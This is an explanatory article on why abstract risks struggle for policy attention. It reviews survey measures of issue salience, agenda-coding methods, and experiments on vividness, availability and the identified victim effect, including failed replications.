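# Why abstract risks struggle to gain policy attention: vividness, sentiment and issue framing

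## What policy attention is and what makes a risk abstract

Policy attention is the time, hearings, bills and money that governments give to an issue. It is scarce because a legislature can hold only so many hearings in a session, and a minister who spends a week on floods has less time for pandemics. Some risks get a law and a budget within months, while others that appear to threaten as many lives wait for decades. One group of explanations is psychological and holds that people respond to dangers they can picture, and politicians respond to the public. This account is plausible but easy to overstate, because several famous experiments behind it have failed to replicate and governments have sometimes acted on dangers that nobody had yet seen.

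### Two hazards with the same expected toll

A risk is a possibility of harm. Multiplying how likely the harm is by how bad it would be gives the expected harm, which is the average loss per year over a very long period.

Suppose Hazard A kills 10 people every year. Hazard B has a 0.1% chance each year of killing 10,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, because 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

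The two risks look very different over a four-year term of government. A kills 40 people, and each year brings funerals, bereaved families and local news reports. B has a 99.9% chance of doing no harm in any one year, so a government that ignores it has a 99.6% chance (0.999 to the fourth power, if the years are independent) of seeing no harm from it during the term. A voter would have to wait about 693 years to have an even chance of seeing B strike.

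The same asymmetry affects prevention. A programme that halves A cuts the deaths in a term from 40 to 20, and anyone can count them. A programme that halves the yearly chance of B saves just as many lives in expectation, but it changes the visible record only by raising the chance of a term with no deaths from B from 99.6% to 99.8%.

A and B may deserve different amounts of attention even though their expected harm is equal. Ten thousand deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals in a way that ten a year never would, which is a reason to give B more. But an hour of a committee's time does the most good where it reduces harm the most, and that might be A. The example also assumes that everyone knows the 0.1% probability exactly, and real governments rarely have such exact knowledge.

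### What makes a risk abstract

An abstract risk is one that people know mainly through argument or statistics, with few or no past cases to picture. Hazard B is abstract now but would stop being abstract if it struck. Risks can be more or less abstract, depending on both the hazard and what people have seen.

Nuclear war falls somewhere between a concrete risk and an abstract one. American bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, but nobody has seen an exchange between two nuclear powers. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviews more than 50 surveys and experiments on how ordinary Americans thought about it. Respondents in one Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and in national polls about 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet people pictured it vaguely. Their descriptions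 contained about twice as much abstract content ("utter destruction") as concrete content, and more about ruined buildings than about injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima spoke almost entirely of human misery. People reported fear when an interviewer brought the subject up but seldom worried about it otherwise. About 77% favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but most of them wrote no letters, signed no petitions and joined no organisations.

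As Fiske points out, most people do very little about any political question beyond voting, so their inaction on nuclear war is weak evidence that abstract risks in particular leave people unmoved.

### Concern, salience and support

The nuclear surveys mix three distinct attitudes. Concern is agreement, when asked, that something is worrying. Salience is how high a person ranks an issue against other issues. Policy support is approval of a particular measure, such as the freeze. A person can be very concerned about an issue and strongly support a measure to address it, but still rank the issue near the bottom of the list.

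Climate change in Britain is a well-documented case. Crawley, Coffé and Chapman (2019), in *Public opinion on climate change*, surveyed 787 people online in August 2018. They asked respondents how certain they were that the climate was changing, how serious the problem was and what the government should do. They also asked them to rank eight issues by importance to the country. Respondents were not told beforehand that the survey was about the climate. The researchers then used a statistical technique to group people with similar answers into five "publics".

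The largest group, about a third of the sample, scored 6.5 out of 7 for belief in climate change but ranked it seventh out of eight issues on average. A little over half of this group were likely to think the government was doing too little about it, though most were unwilling to pay higher taxes for it. The next largest group, 29% of the sample, believed in climate change almost unanimously (6.9 out of 7) and ranked it fifth on average. Only one group, 17% of the sample, typically ranked it in the top three. Outright deniers made up 6%. If anything, these figures overstate the priority people gave the issue, since the sample leaned young and left-wing before weighting and the fieldwork took place at the end of the hottest British summer on record.

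### How pollsters measure salience

The oldest tool is an open question that George Gallup devised in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words and may name more than one problem. Pollsters can also read out issues and ask people to rate each one, for example by seriousness or importance. Before elections, they often ask whether each issue is "very important" to the respondent's vote.

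These methods give very different results. Crawley and colleagues cite a 2015 poll in which 77% of people in the UK rated climate change a very or somewhat serious problem, and a 2016 study in which 2% named it in response to an open question about the most important issue facing the country. There is a similar gap in the United States in 2026. The table compares answers to the open question, which Gallup (2026) asked 1,001 adults in May, with ratings that Pew Research Center (2026) collected from registered voters ahead of the November midterm elections.

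| Issue | Named as most important problem (Gallup) | "Very important" to vote (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 37% (all economic problems) | 84% |
| Healthcare | 2% | 68% |
| Education | 2% | 62% |
| Immigration | 8% | 59% |
| Crime | 2% | 52% (violent crime) |
| Environment and climate | 1% | 41% |

Artificial intelligence fits the pattern, with 44% on Pew's list and under half a per cent for "computers/technology" on Gallup's. The two polls were taken at different times and sampled different groups, but gaps of fifty or sixty points come from differences in the questions.

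Part of the reason is that people recognise an issue on a list more easily than they recall it unprompted. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote, both with and without a list of options. When the economy was on a list, 58% chose it, compared with 35% who named it when there was no list. The list added 23 points even during a financial crisis, so lists can presumably also add a good deal to the figures for issues that are less on people's minds.

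Ratings also don't make respondents choose between issues. Pew's sixteen percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of the sixteen issues "very important", whereas Gallup's respondents gave about 1.3 answers each. Good Authority (2024) makes the same criticism, that respondents can rate everything very important even though people can think hard about only a handful of issues. It adds that researchers doubt how well such statements predict votes. The order of the items on a rated list still gives some information about salience (climate and environment came thirteenth of Pew's sixteen), but the raw percentage is closer to a measure of concern.

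The wording of the open question also makes people less likely to name dangers that lie in the future or threaten more than one country. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, randomly gave 906 Americans one of four versions. When the question was about the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment first. When it was about the world today, 7% did, and for the world in the future, 14%. The last version asked which future problem would be gravest for the world "if nothing is done to stop it", and the share reached 25%, ahead of every other answer, while the economy fell from 49% to 10%. Terrorism rose too, from 2% to 10%. A larger experiment with twelve wordings measured the effect of each change separately. Moving from the country to the world added 10 percentage points to the environment's share, moving from today to the future added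 6, and the clause about nothing being done added 2.

So a score of 1% on Gallup's question does not mean that 99% of people are indifferent. In a companion telephone survey by Yeager and colleagues, 76% wanted the federal government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into serious problems of the future. Still, the standard question captures fairly well how a future risk has to compete with today's problems for a place on the agenda.

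The word "problem" creates a subtler difficulty. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the open question mixes how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going. In his model, each issue has an importance, *I*, and a problem status, *P*, which is the distance between what a person wants and what they are getting. An issue is an "important problem" to the degree *I × P*, and the most important problem is the issue with the highest product.

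For example, a voter might give the economy an importance of 0.5 and a problem status of 4, for a product of 2.0, and flood defence 0.3 and 2, for a product of 0.6. The voter then names the economy as the most important problem. If the economy recovers and its problem status drops to 1, its product falls to 0.5 and the voter names flood defence, although nothing about floods has changed. This makes real survey trends hard to interpret. Gallup's figure for immigration fell from 20% in February 2026 to 8% in May, while the share naming some economic problem rose from 25% to 37%. Nobody can tell from those numbers alone whether immigration had come to seem less of a problem or other worries had crowded it out. Asking about the most important "issue" instead doesn't help much, since Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* that people give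 strikingly similar answers.

In a year when Hazard B causes no harm, many people will see no gap between what they want and what they have. In the model, *P* is then close to zero, and so is the product, however much they would care if prompted to think about the hazard.

Sample size also limits what Gallup's polls can detect. One per cent of the sample is about ten people, and the margin of error for the full sample is four percentage points either way. If public interest in an abstract risk doubled or halved, a single monthly poll could not detect the change.

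### How researchers measure policy attention

Governments leave better records of their attention than voters do. The standard method for measuring it comes from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who wanted to trace how attention to subjects such as nuclear power and pesticides had risen and fallen in the United States. *The Comparative Agendas Project*, by Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman, describes the procedure as very simple: researchers record a minimum of information about every activity on a topic, then count the activities. Baumgartner and Jones used it to cover more than 22,000 media stories and more than 6,500 congressional hearings for their 1993 book.

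The Comparative Agendas Project, which grew out of that work, now covers many countries. Its coders place each item, whether a bill, a hearing or a newspaper story, in one of 21 major topics and 220 subtopics, according to the *CAP Codebook*. For hearings, they also record details listed in the project's *Hearings Codebook 19.2*, including whether the committee was considering a particular bill and whether it was dealing with appropriations.

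Those details matter because the forms of attention require different amounts of effort and commitment. A hearing takes a morning and commits nobody to anything. A bill needs drafting and a sponsor, but most bills in Congress die without a vote. Spending is the most demanding form and the slowest to change, so a risk new to the agenda will tend to appear in hearings well before it appears in a budget. Many hearings without funding are a different kind of attention from a budget line that no committee ever discusses. Unfamiliar risks are also harder to count, because a danger without its own subtopic may be scattered across several. The codebook advises analysts studying a particular issue to check the text descriptions as well as the codes.

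None of these counts measures protection. A legislature can hold fifty hearings on a hazard and leave it exactly as dangerous as before.

### The thesis and its rivals

The thesis is that hazard B gets less policy attention than hazard A because of how people think and how institutions work. On this view, people give too little weight to harms they cannot picture and to probabilities as small as 0.1%. Institutions add to the bias because elections happen every few years and officials get little credit for preventing a disaster.

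Three other explanations would produce the same neglect with little help from psychology. One is honest uncertainty about whether the risk is real. Nobody hands a minister the figure of 0.1%. Experts may put it at 1% or at one in a million, and waiting for better evidence can be sensible. If this were the main obstacle, attention should follow expert agreement, whether or not a disaster had occurred. The British climate survey counts against it as a full account of public opinion, at least on that issue, because the largest group of respondents had few doubts that climate change was happening and still ranked it next to last. (They were much less sure that it was harming anyone yet.)

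Organised interests are another rival explanation. Those who would bear the costs of regulation are often well organised, while the possible victims of Hazard B do not know who they are. Good Authority's explainer cites gun control in the United States as a policy that has majority support in polls but fails against a smaller number of voters who care intensely. Gun deaths are a very concrete danger, far more like Hazard A than Hazard B, yet their vividness has not been enough to overcome that opposition.

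The last alternative explanation is that abstract risks lack an obvious remedy. Legislators may neglect a danger simply because nobody has proposed a workable measure, and citizens may stop thinking about it because they see nothing they could do. Fiske found no evidence that Americans expected their own actions to affect the chance of nuclear war. Where this explanation holds, an abstract risk with a cheap, well-understood remedy should have much less trouble gaining policy attention.

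The explanations can also work together, which makes them hard to separate in any single case. A clean test would compare a hazard that people can picture with one that they can't, and the two would need equally good evidence, equally strong opponents and equally plausible remedies. Such pairs are rare, so much of the evidence for the psychological account comes from experiments.

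## Vividness and when it changes judgment

Many of those experiments test an idea from *Human Inference*, a 1980 book by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. They argued that vivid information sways people more than dull information, even when the dull information is better evidence. If they were right, a news report on the funeral of one person killed by Hazard A could sway people more than a table of probabilities for Hazard B. Later research supports the weaker claim that vivid messages are slightly more persuasive on average, with many exceptions.

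### What makes information vivid

Nisbett and Ross define vivid information by three qualities, and their definition is still widely used, according to *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016). Vivid information is emotionally interesting, which depends partly on the audience, since news of a burst dam means more to someone whose sister lives below it. It is also concrete and easy to picture. Finally, it is close in time, in place or to the senses, as when someone sees a flood instead of reading about it.

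Information can have one of these features without the others. A burglary statistic for one's own street is close but abstract, while an eyewitness account of a medieval plague is concrete even though the event is remote. Researchers therefore have to choose which features to vary, and Blondé and Girandola counted twelve kinds of manipulation, including photographs, testimonials and sound effects.

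Vividness is a quality of information, so it is not the opposite of abstractness in a risk. A good film could present even Hazard B vividly. Availability is different again, because it depends on how easily examples come to mind for a particular person at a particular moment. A dull fact that someone hears every day can be highly available. Nor does availability guarantee salience, since a voter may remember a shark attack in detail yet rank beach safety far below the economy. (Psychologists also use "salience" for whatever stands out from its surroundings. Pham, Meyvis and Zhou (2000), in *Beyond the Obvious*, varied it separately from vividness.)

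### Ease of recall and judged frequency

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily instances come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes instances easy to recall.

In one experiment, 152 people were asked whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as words that begin with K. But people find it much easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters. For every letter, the median estimate was that it appears twice as often in first place as in third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

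Another experiment used a recorded list of 39 names. Some participants heard the names of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard the reverse. People who tried to write down the names remembered 12.3 of the famous ones on average and 8.4 of the others. A separate group judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

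That result leaves open whether people relied on how easy recall felt or on how many names they recalled. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in a 1991 experiment, described in Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998). Some participants recalled six examples of their own assertive behaviour and others recalled twelve. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because finding twelve examples was hard. The effect disappeared when the researchers led people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant.

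The best-known evidence on real dangers is a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues. As Read the Sequences' *Availability* recounts, participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. These errors fit the availability account, since people hear more about murders than suicides, but the study did not test this by varying what participants remembered.

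Many dangers that concern governments are one-off events, so people have no past instances to recall. Tversky and Kahneman had no experiments on such events, but they suggested that people try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. People then treat the event as nearly impossible if no plausible story comes to mind, and as probable if they think of one compelling story, according to this hypothesis.

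On this account, people could either underrate or overrate Hazard B. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who concluded in 1962 that people managing land on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. But Tversky and Kahneman also expected a film about an accidental nuclear war to make viewers think such a war was more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll tested how imagining an outcome affects expectations, and reported the results in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did.

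### From a vivid report to a judgment

Vividness is one thing that could make an event easy to recall. On this account, a vivid report attracts attention, so people remember it better. Later it comes to mind easily, and that ease makes the event seem likely. The experiments on letters, names and elections support the last step, but the earlier steps need separate evidence.

Before running one of their studies, Pham and colleagues checked whether vivid material attracts attention. They showed 44 people two holiday prizes, one described briefly and the other in a vivid testimonial, and asked which had attracted more of their attention. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equal attention, the average was 4.6, slightly in favour of the vivid one, but the vivid description was also much longer. The effect on memory is better established. *Correlations between imagery and memory across stimuli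 and across subjects* (1979) describes the ease of picturing something as an excellent predictor of whether people will remember it.

Better memory for vivid information may not be what changes people's judgments. Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis tested this in 1986. As Wylie Communications' *Concrete writing style moves readers to act* describes, participants acted as jurors deciding whether a Mrs Johnson was fit to care for her seven-year-old son. They heard eight arguments in her favour and eight against, with vivid details on one side only. One favourable argument, for example, mentioned the boy's Star Wars toothbrush. Vivid details affected both what participants remembered and how they judged. If memory explained the effect on judgment, the participants who remembered more of the vivid arguments should also have shifted their judgments most. According to Blondé and Girandola, Shedler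 and Manis's statistical modelling showed no such connection.

A doctoral thesis from Purdue University, *The role of imagery in memory for descriptions of behavioral episodes*, similarly reports that participants remembered more of the concrete information about a person's behaviour, but that the abstract information had more influence on their impressions.

Some evidence favours a role for memory. Reyes, Thompson and Bower found in 1980 that vivid details had no immediate effect on judgments but did have one after a delay, as one would expect if people forget dull details sooner. Blondé and Girandola also found larger effects in experiments whose participants recalled more of the message. But that comparison used only eight experiments for attitudes and four for intentions, and it compared whole experiments. A message with more arguments gives people more to recall, so the pattern may have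 little to do with memory.

### The case against a general effect

In an influential study published in 1977, Eugene Borgida and Nisbett gave prospective psychology majors information about courses. Some students read average ratings from large numbers of people who had taken each course, while others heard a few older students comment on the courses in person. The comments had a substantial effect on which courses students chose and the averages had little, although the averages summarised far more experience. However, the conditions differed in more than vividness. A live speaker can give reasons, for instance, and students may want to fit in with older students they have met.

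Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all" (quoted by Blondé and Girandola). In 1988 Taylor, Thompson and two colleagues suggested why so many people believe in the effect. Participants in their two experiments rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but vividness did not change their attitudes. An organisation that chooses its campaign material by asking people how persuasive they find it could easily overestimate the effect of vividness in the same way.

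One defence is that researchers had not made their vivid messages vivid enough. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, point out that this could explain the experiments that found no effect, but not the several in which the vivid message was less persuasive than the dull one. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, argue that whether vividness makes a message more or less persuasive depends on whether the information that comes to mind is favourable. If a vivid advert reminds people of what they dislike about a product, it should backfire.

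### Competition for attention and details that fit

Another explanation Taylor and Thompson gave for the weak results is that people in a typical experiment receive a single message and know that they should concentrate on it, so making it vivid does not increase their attention. Outside the laboratory, messages compete for attention, and people may notice a vivid one over the others.

Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly tested this in 1993 with recorded messages, including one arguing that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats. They told some participants to pay attention and let others attend to whatever they liked. The theory predicts that the vivid message will be more persuasive when attention is free. According to Smith and Shaffer, Frey and Eagly expected this too, but in two experiments they found the vivid message less persuasive than the dull one under those conditions.

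Smith and Shaffer thought that the vivid details in Frey and Eagly's message had worked against its argument. The message described the terrorists as "foaming martyrs", and readers who pictured one on their flight would probably want a warning. Smith and Shaffer therefore compared vivid details that fitted the message with vivid details that didn't. In their first experiment, 45 students read advice against smoking, drinking and overeating. In the dull version, alcohol slowed reactions and made accidents more likely. In the version with fitting details, slow reactions led to "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". In the version with details that didn't fit, alcohol slowed reactions "to a snail's pace". Students who read the fitting details recalled 6.5 arguments on average, compared with 4.2 in each of the other two groups.

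The second experiment, with 288 students, again used airline threats. Some students read strong arguments for keeping the threats quiet, and others read weak ones (for example, that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet). People who think carefully about a message should agree with strong arguments much more than with weak ones, so the gap in agreement shows how carefully the students read. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 9.

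| Version | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, details don't fit | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
| Vivid, details fit | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

Fitting details did little for the weak arguments but seemed to make people more responsive to good ones, so a campaign about an abstract risk would still need a convincing case. This difference appeared mainly among students who scored low on a scale of how much they enjoy thinking. The contrast between low and high scorers is suggestive at best, because it was not statistically significant.

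The fit between vivid details and the argument doesn't explain much of the disagreement between experiments, though. Blondé and Girandola classified 31 experiments by whether the details matched the argument and found no clear difference in their effects on attitudes. Their estimate was imprecise, so matching details could still have a moderate benefit or a small disadvantage.

### The size of the effect

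Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. They measured the effect of vividness as *d*, the difference between the average scores of the vivid and dull groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. *d* was 0.31 for attitudes (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43) and 0.39 for intentions (0.23 to 0.56). If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.31 means that a random member of the vivid group has a 59% chance of scoring higher than a random member of the dull group, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

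When Blondé and Girandola left out the outliers, the average effects fell by almost half, to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. They describe their findings as unchanged because both effects remained statistically significant. An effect of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen person who received the vivid message has about a 55% chance of holding a more favorable attitude toward its position than a randomly chosen person who received the non-vivid one.

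Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to drop studies that reported a non-significant result without giving averages, and those studies are likely to have found little effect. Their plots were also lopsided, as happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished. They judged publication bias unlikely because a formal test for it narrowly missed significance (p = .07 for attitudes and .09 for intentions), but with so few studies, a result that close to significance is weak evidence that there was no bias.

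The results also varied widely, from −0.46 to 1.82 for attitudes. Vividness helped more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease. For attitudes, this difference was 0.41, larger than the average effect. This suggests that vividness is less useful for warning the public about risks. Testimonials were associated with larger effects on intentions, and simple contrasts between concrete and abstract material with smaller ones.

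Few of the experiments dealt with anything like public policy. Only three fell outside health and commerce, and one of those concerned chemistry teaching. In the other two, vividness had effects on attitudes of −0.11 and −0.46, the second in Frey and Eagly's experiment. Two results are too few to establish that vividness makes messages about public issues less persuasive, but they give no reason to expect it to work better there than in advertising.

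### Anecdotes against statistics

Debates about risk often set one person's story against a statistic, and early reviews disagreed about which is more persuasive. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the question in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, a meta-analysis of 61 papers, and concluded that the answer depends on emotional engagement. Anecdotes are more persuasive when a threat is severe, when the issue concerns health or when it affects the person deciding. Statistics are more persuasive under the opposite conditions.

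For an abstract risk, these conditions favour different kinds of evidence. A disaster that kills 10,000 people is severe, which should favour anecdotes. But if the likely victims are strangers or people not yet born, the same findings suggest that statistics would work better. A hazard that has never occurred also has no survivors to tell their stories, so an advocate can offer only an imagined case or an analogy with another disaster. A separate literature covers identified victims, who add a particular person to the story.

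The answer also depends on what researchers measure. An earlier meta-analysis by Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than anecdotes did, while anecdotes had more influence on intentions. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) gives climate change and seat belts as examples of topics where anecdotes were less likely to change attitudes. A story might therefore persuade someone to buckle up without changing their view of how dangerous driving is. This distinction matters for policy because supporting a law about a distant danger is closer to an attitude than to a personal plan.

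Stories also influence decisions unrelated to health. In *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win*, Giberson describes research on accounting decisions in which anecdotes swayed people even when they also had more informative statistics. Encouraging them to think scientifically or to think of counterarguments reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Telling stories can also affect how people see the speaker. In *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (Clark, Green and Simons, 2019), 235 students read a conversation in which a man recommended a bank. They rated his competence at 3.38 out of 5 when he told a story about a friend's good experience and 3.65 when he gave statistics. They rated his warmth slightly higher when he told the story (3.80 versus 3.70). A scientist who replaces figures with anecdotes could lose a little of the authority that makes people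 listen.

Besides telling a story or giving a bare number, advocates can use charts that explain a risk step by step. Fansher and colleagues tested charts showing how a small risk of infection adds up over a dinner with several guests. In a follow-up study, these charts increased trust in the data by making people feel that they understood it, whereas anecdotes had no significant effect on understanding.

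### Noticing an issue and judging it

Taylor and Thompson's argument about competition suggests that vividness in politics may affect which problem people notice more than what they conclude once they are paying attention. A legislator who has heard two hours of expert testimony on Hazard B may not need a vivid story, but the hearing might never have been held without one.

The experiments on persuasion can't show whether vividness draws attention to an issue, because the researcher chooses the topic and the participants read or hear whatever they are given. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder came closer to testing that idea in *News That Matters* (1987). They showed people television news that presented a national problem either through the troubles of particular individuals or in more general terms, then measured how important they thought the problem was. The personal stories raised its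 perceived importance no more than the general reports did, and sometimes less. This counts against the idea, though the viewers could not change the channel.

A result from Pham and colleagues offers a little support. They asked 83 Belgian students to imagine that they had won one holiday and could swap it for another, which came with a vivid testimonial. Students rated their own, less vivid prize at 4.9 on average when the testimonial was glowing, compared with 5.5 when it was lukewarm. Changing their prize made no difference to their ratings of the vivid alternative. However, holidays are very different from public problems. A proper test would present several public problems at once, vary which of them had the vivid material and record which ones people chose to read about and later named as important.

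## Identified victims, statistical victims and large numbers

Vivid reports of public dangers usually centre on a person, who may move people for reasons other than the vivid details. In a 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between identified and statistical victims. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needed an expensive operation to live until Christmas, he wrote, donations would swamp the post office. Few people would cry over a report that, without a sales tax, hospitals in Massachusetts would get worse and slightly more patients would die. The girl is an identified victim because she is a particular person known to be in danger, while the patients are statistical victims because some of them will die but nobody knows which.

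Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, describe how the American public sent more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987. By their account, the same money spent on preventive care could have saved hundreds of children, but it is hard to raise money for that.

A strong preference for identified victims would be bad news for Hazard B, which has only statistical victims until the day it strikes.

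### What sets the girl apart

Schelling's girl differs from the hospital patients in at least four ways. She is a definite person, she is alone, readers know her age and hair colour, and she is already ill. It is important to separate these differences when a risk is abstract, because an imagined victim can be alone and described in detail but can't be a definite person or already harmed.

Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible causes of the preference for identified victims: vivid detail, whether the harmful event had already happened, certainty, and the share of the endangered group that a rescue would save. Certainty differs because the girl will definitely die without help, whereas a forecast of hospital deaths could be too high or too low. The share differs because an identified victim is a group of one, so saving her saves the whole group.

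In the first study, 86 people rated how important it was to deal with various dangers, compared with other risks the government is responsible for. The scenarios came in pairs. The two scenarios in each pair differed in one respect and were separated by other questions. The table shows how many people rated one scenario in a pair above the other.

| Pair of scenarios | Favoured the first | Favoured the second | Rated them equal |
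|---|---|---|---|
| Described victim or anonymous victim | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Ten certain deaths or about ten expected deaths | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Saving 25 of 25 people or 25 of 50,000 | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Person already exposed to poison or about to be | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Giving details about the victim, a young secretary injured on her way to visit her parents, did not make people care more about her. People also cared slightly more about preventing an exposure than treating one. Another 41 people compared the scenarios in each pair directly. Their preference for preventing certain deaths was no longer significant, but they still favoured saving 25 of 25 people by 21 to 3.

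A second study, with 121 visitors to an airport, gave similar results. People gave higher priority to protecting pedestrians at a dangerous junction when two deaths there were presented as two of the four at that junction rather than two of 1,700 across Pennsylvania, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Adding personal details or a photograph to a news story about a man or woman trapped by an earthquake did not increase support for a costly rescue measure.

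Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the share of the group saved might explain the whole effect. But they acknowledge that a programme that saves 25 of 25 people may simply sound more effective. The choice of group is also often arbitrary. The 10,000 deaths from Hazard B would be 0.02% of a country of 50 million, or everyone in one town.

### A victim or the victim

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that the share saved was the full explanation. Even a name could make people more sympathetic, so they looked for a way to make a victim definite without revealing anything about that person.

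In their laboratory experiment, 76 students each began with $10. Half the students in a session lost their money in a draw, and those who kept theirs could share it with a loser. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned who the loser was. Students gave $3.42 on average when they had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they had not. Because the researchers assigned whole sessions to one version or the other, the result rests on fewer independent observations than the number of students suggests.

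They then tested the idea with a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for poor families. They paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each for an unrelated survey and gave each person a letter describing four families. Some letters said the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and others said it would choose later. Donations averaged $2.93 when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference that was only just significant (p = .05).

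These experiments come closest to isolating the effect of identification itself. If the difference they found is real, it would favour Hazard A's victims over Hazard B's even if campaigners described both equally well.

### One child or eight

Being the only child in the well may also have helped Jessica McClure. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 students in Jerusalem how much they would give to save either one sick child or eight. The total cost of treatment was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases, so a donation to the group would do eight times as much good. The students received different amounts of information about the children. The table gives the average hypothetical donation in shekels.

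| Information | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Students given full information donated almost twice as much for one child as for a group of eight. Information did not significantly change donations for the group. But each average comes from only about 30 students, whose answers varied greatly. Learning a single child's age seems to have cut donations by almost half, which makes little sense and was not statistically significant. Chance could easily have produced other differences in the table too.

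In a later experiment using real money, Kogut and Ritov paid 78 students ten shekels each and invited them to donate to children with cancer. Those who saw one child gave 6.37 shekels on average, compared with 3.22 for those who saw eight. All the children had names and photographs, so the experiment tested the effect of showing a single child, not of identifying the children. Students who saw one child also reported more distress, and more distressed students gave slightly more. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) attribute the difference to people perceiving an individual as a coherent unit, thinking about them more and forming a stronger impression than they do of a group.

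### A typical charity appeal

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) compared two appeals based on material from Save the Children's website. One had a picture and short description of a hungry girl, and the other had statistics on food shortages in Africa. The 121 participants had each just earned $5. Those who read about the girl donated $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics donated $1.17. The appeals differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which differences mattered.

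These averages come from the half of participants who were not taught about the effect. The other half first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, and they gave an average of $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson removed most of the gap, but only by making people less generous to the girl. Telling the public that it pays too much attention to individual cases might therefore not help statistical victims.

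### The failed replications

In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people helped. In the largest experiments the correlation was close to zero. In one, with 12,802 participants, it was .004.

Publication bias can inflate even a small average like this. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same experiments and found moderate evidence of such bias. After correcting for it, they estimated a correlation of .002, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to .004.

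Maier and colleagues also ran a new version of the experiment with the hungry girl. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as failed. They report a partial eta squared of .000 (95% confidence interval .000 to .003). This statistic is the share of the variation in donations that a factor explains once the researchers set aside variation due to other factors. In the original experiment it was .06 for identification, twenty times the top of the new interval.

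Another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's hypothetical experiments, which had originally involved 112 students, with 2,003 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,835 of them. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and could donate any whole number of dollars. They offered about $3 on average, whether they read about one child or eight and whether or not they saw names and photographs. The children's nationality mattered more, as participants offered less to identified Russian children than to identified American ones. Many people offered the full $5, so the limit may have hidden some differences. But the limit can't explain why the experiment also found no sign that a single identified child caused more distress.

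Other large studies found much the same. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies, with 7,996 participants in total, in which identifying victims changed how people felt but not how much they gave. *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) found that real online donations contradicted the idea that people give less when there are more victims.

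This evidence makes a general effect on donations unlikely. It is weaker evidence against Small and Loewenstein's result, because none of these replications compared a victim already chosen with one still to be chosen. Individual cases can attract huge sums, as Jessica McClure's did, but people remember the appeals that succeeded. Thousands of others with a name and a photograph may have raised very little.

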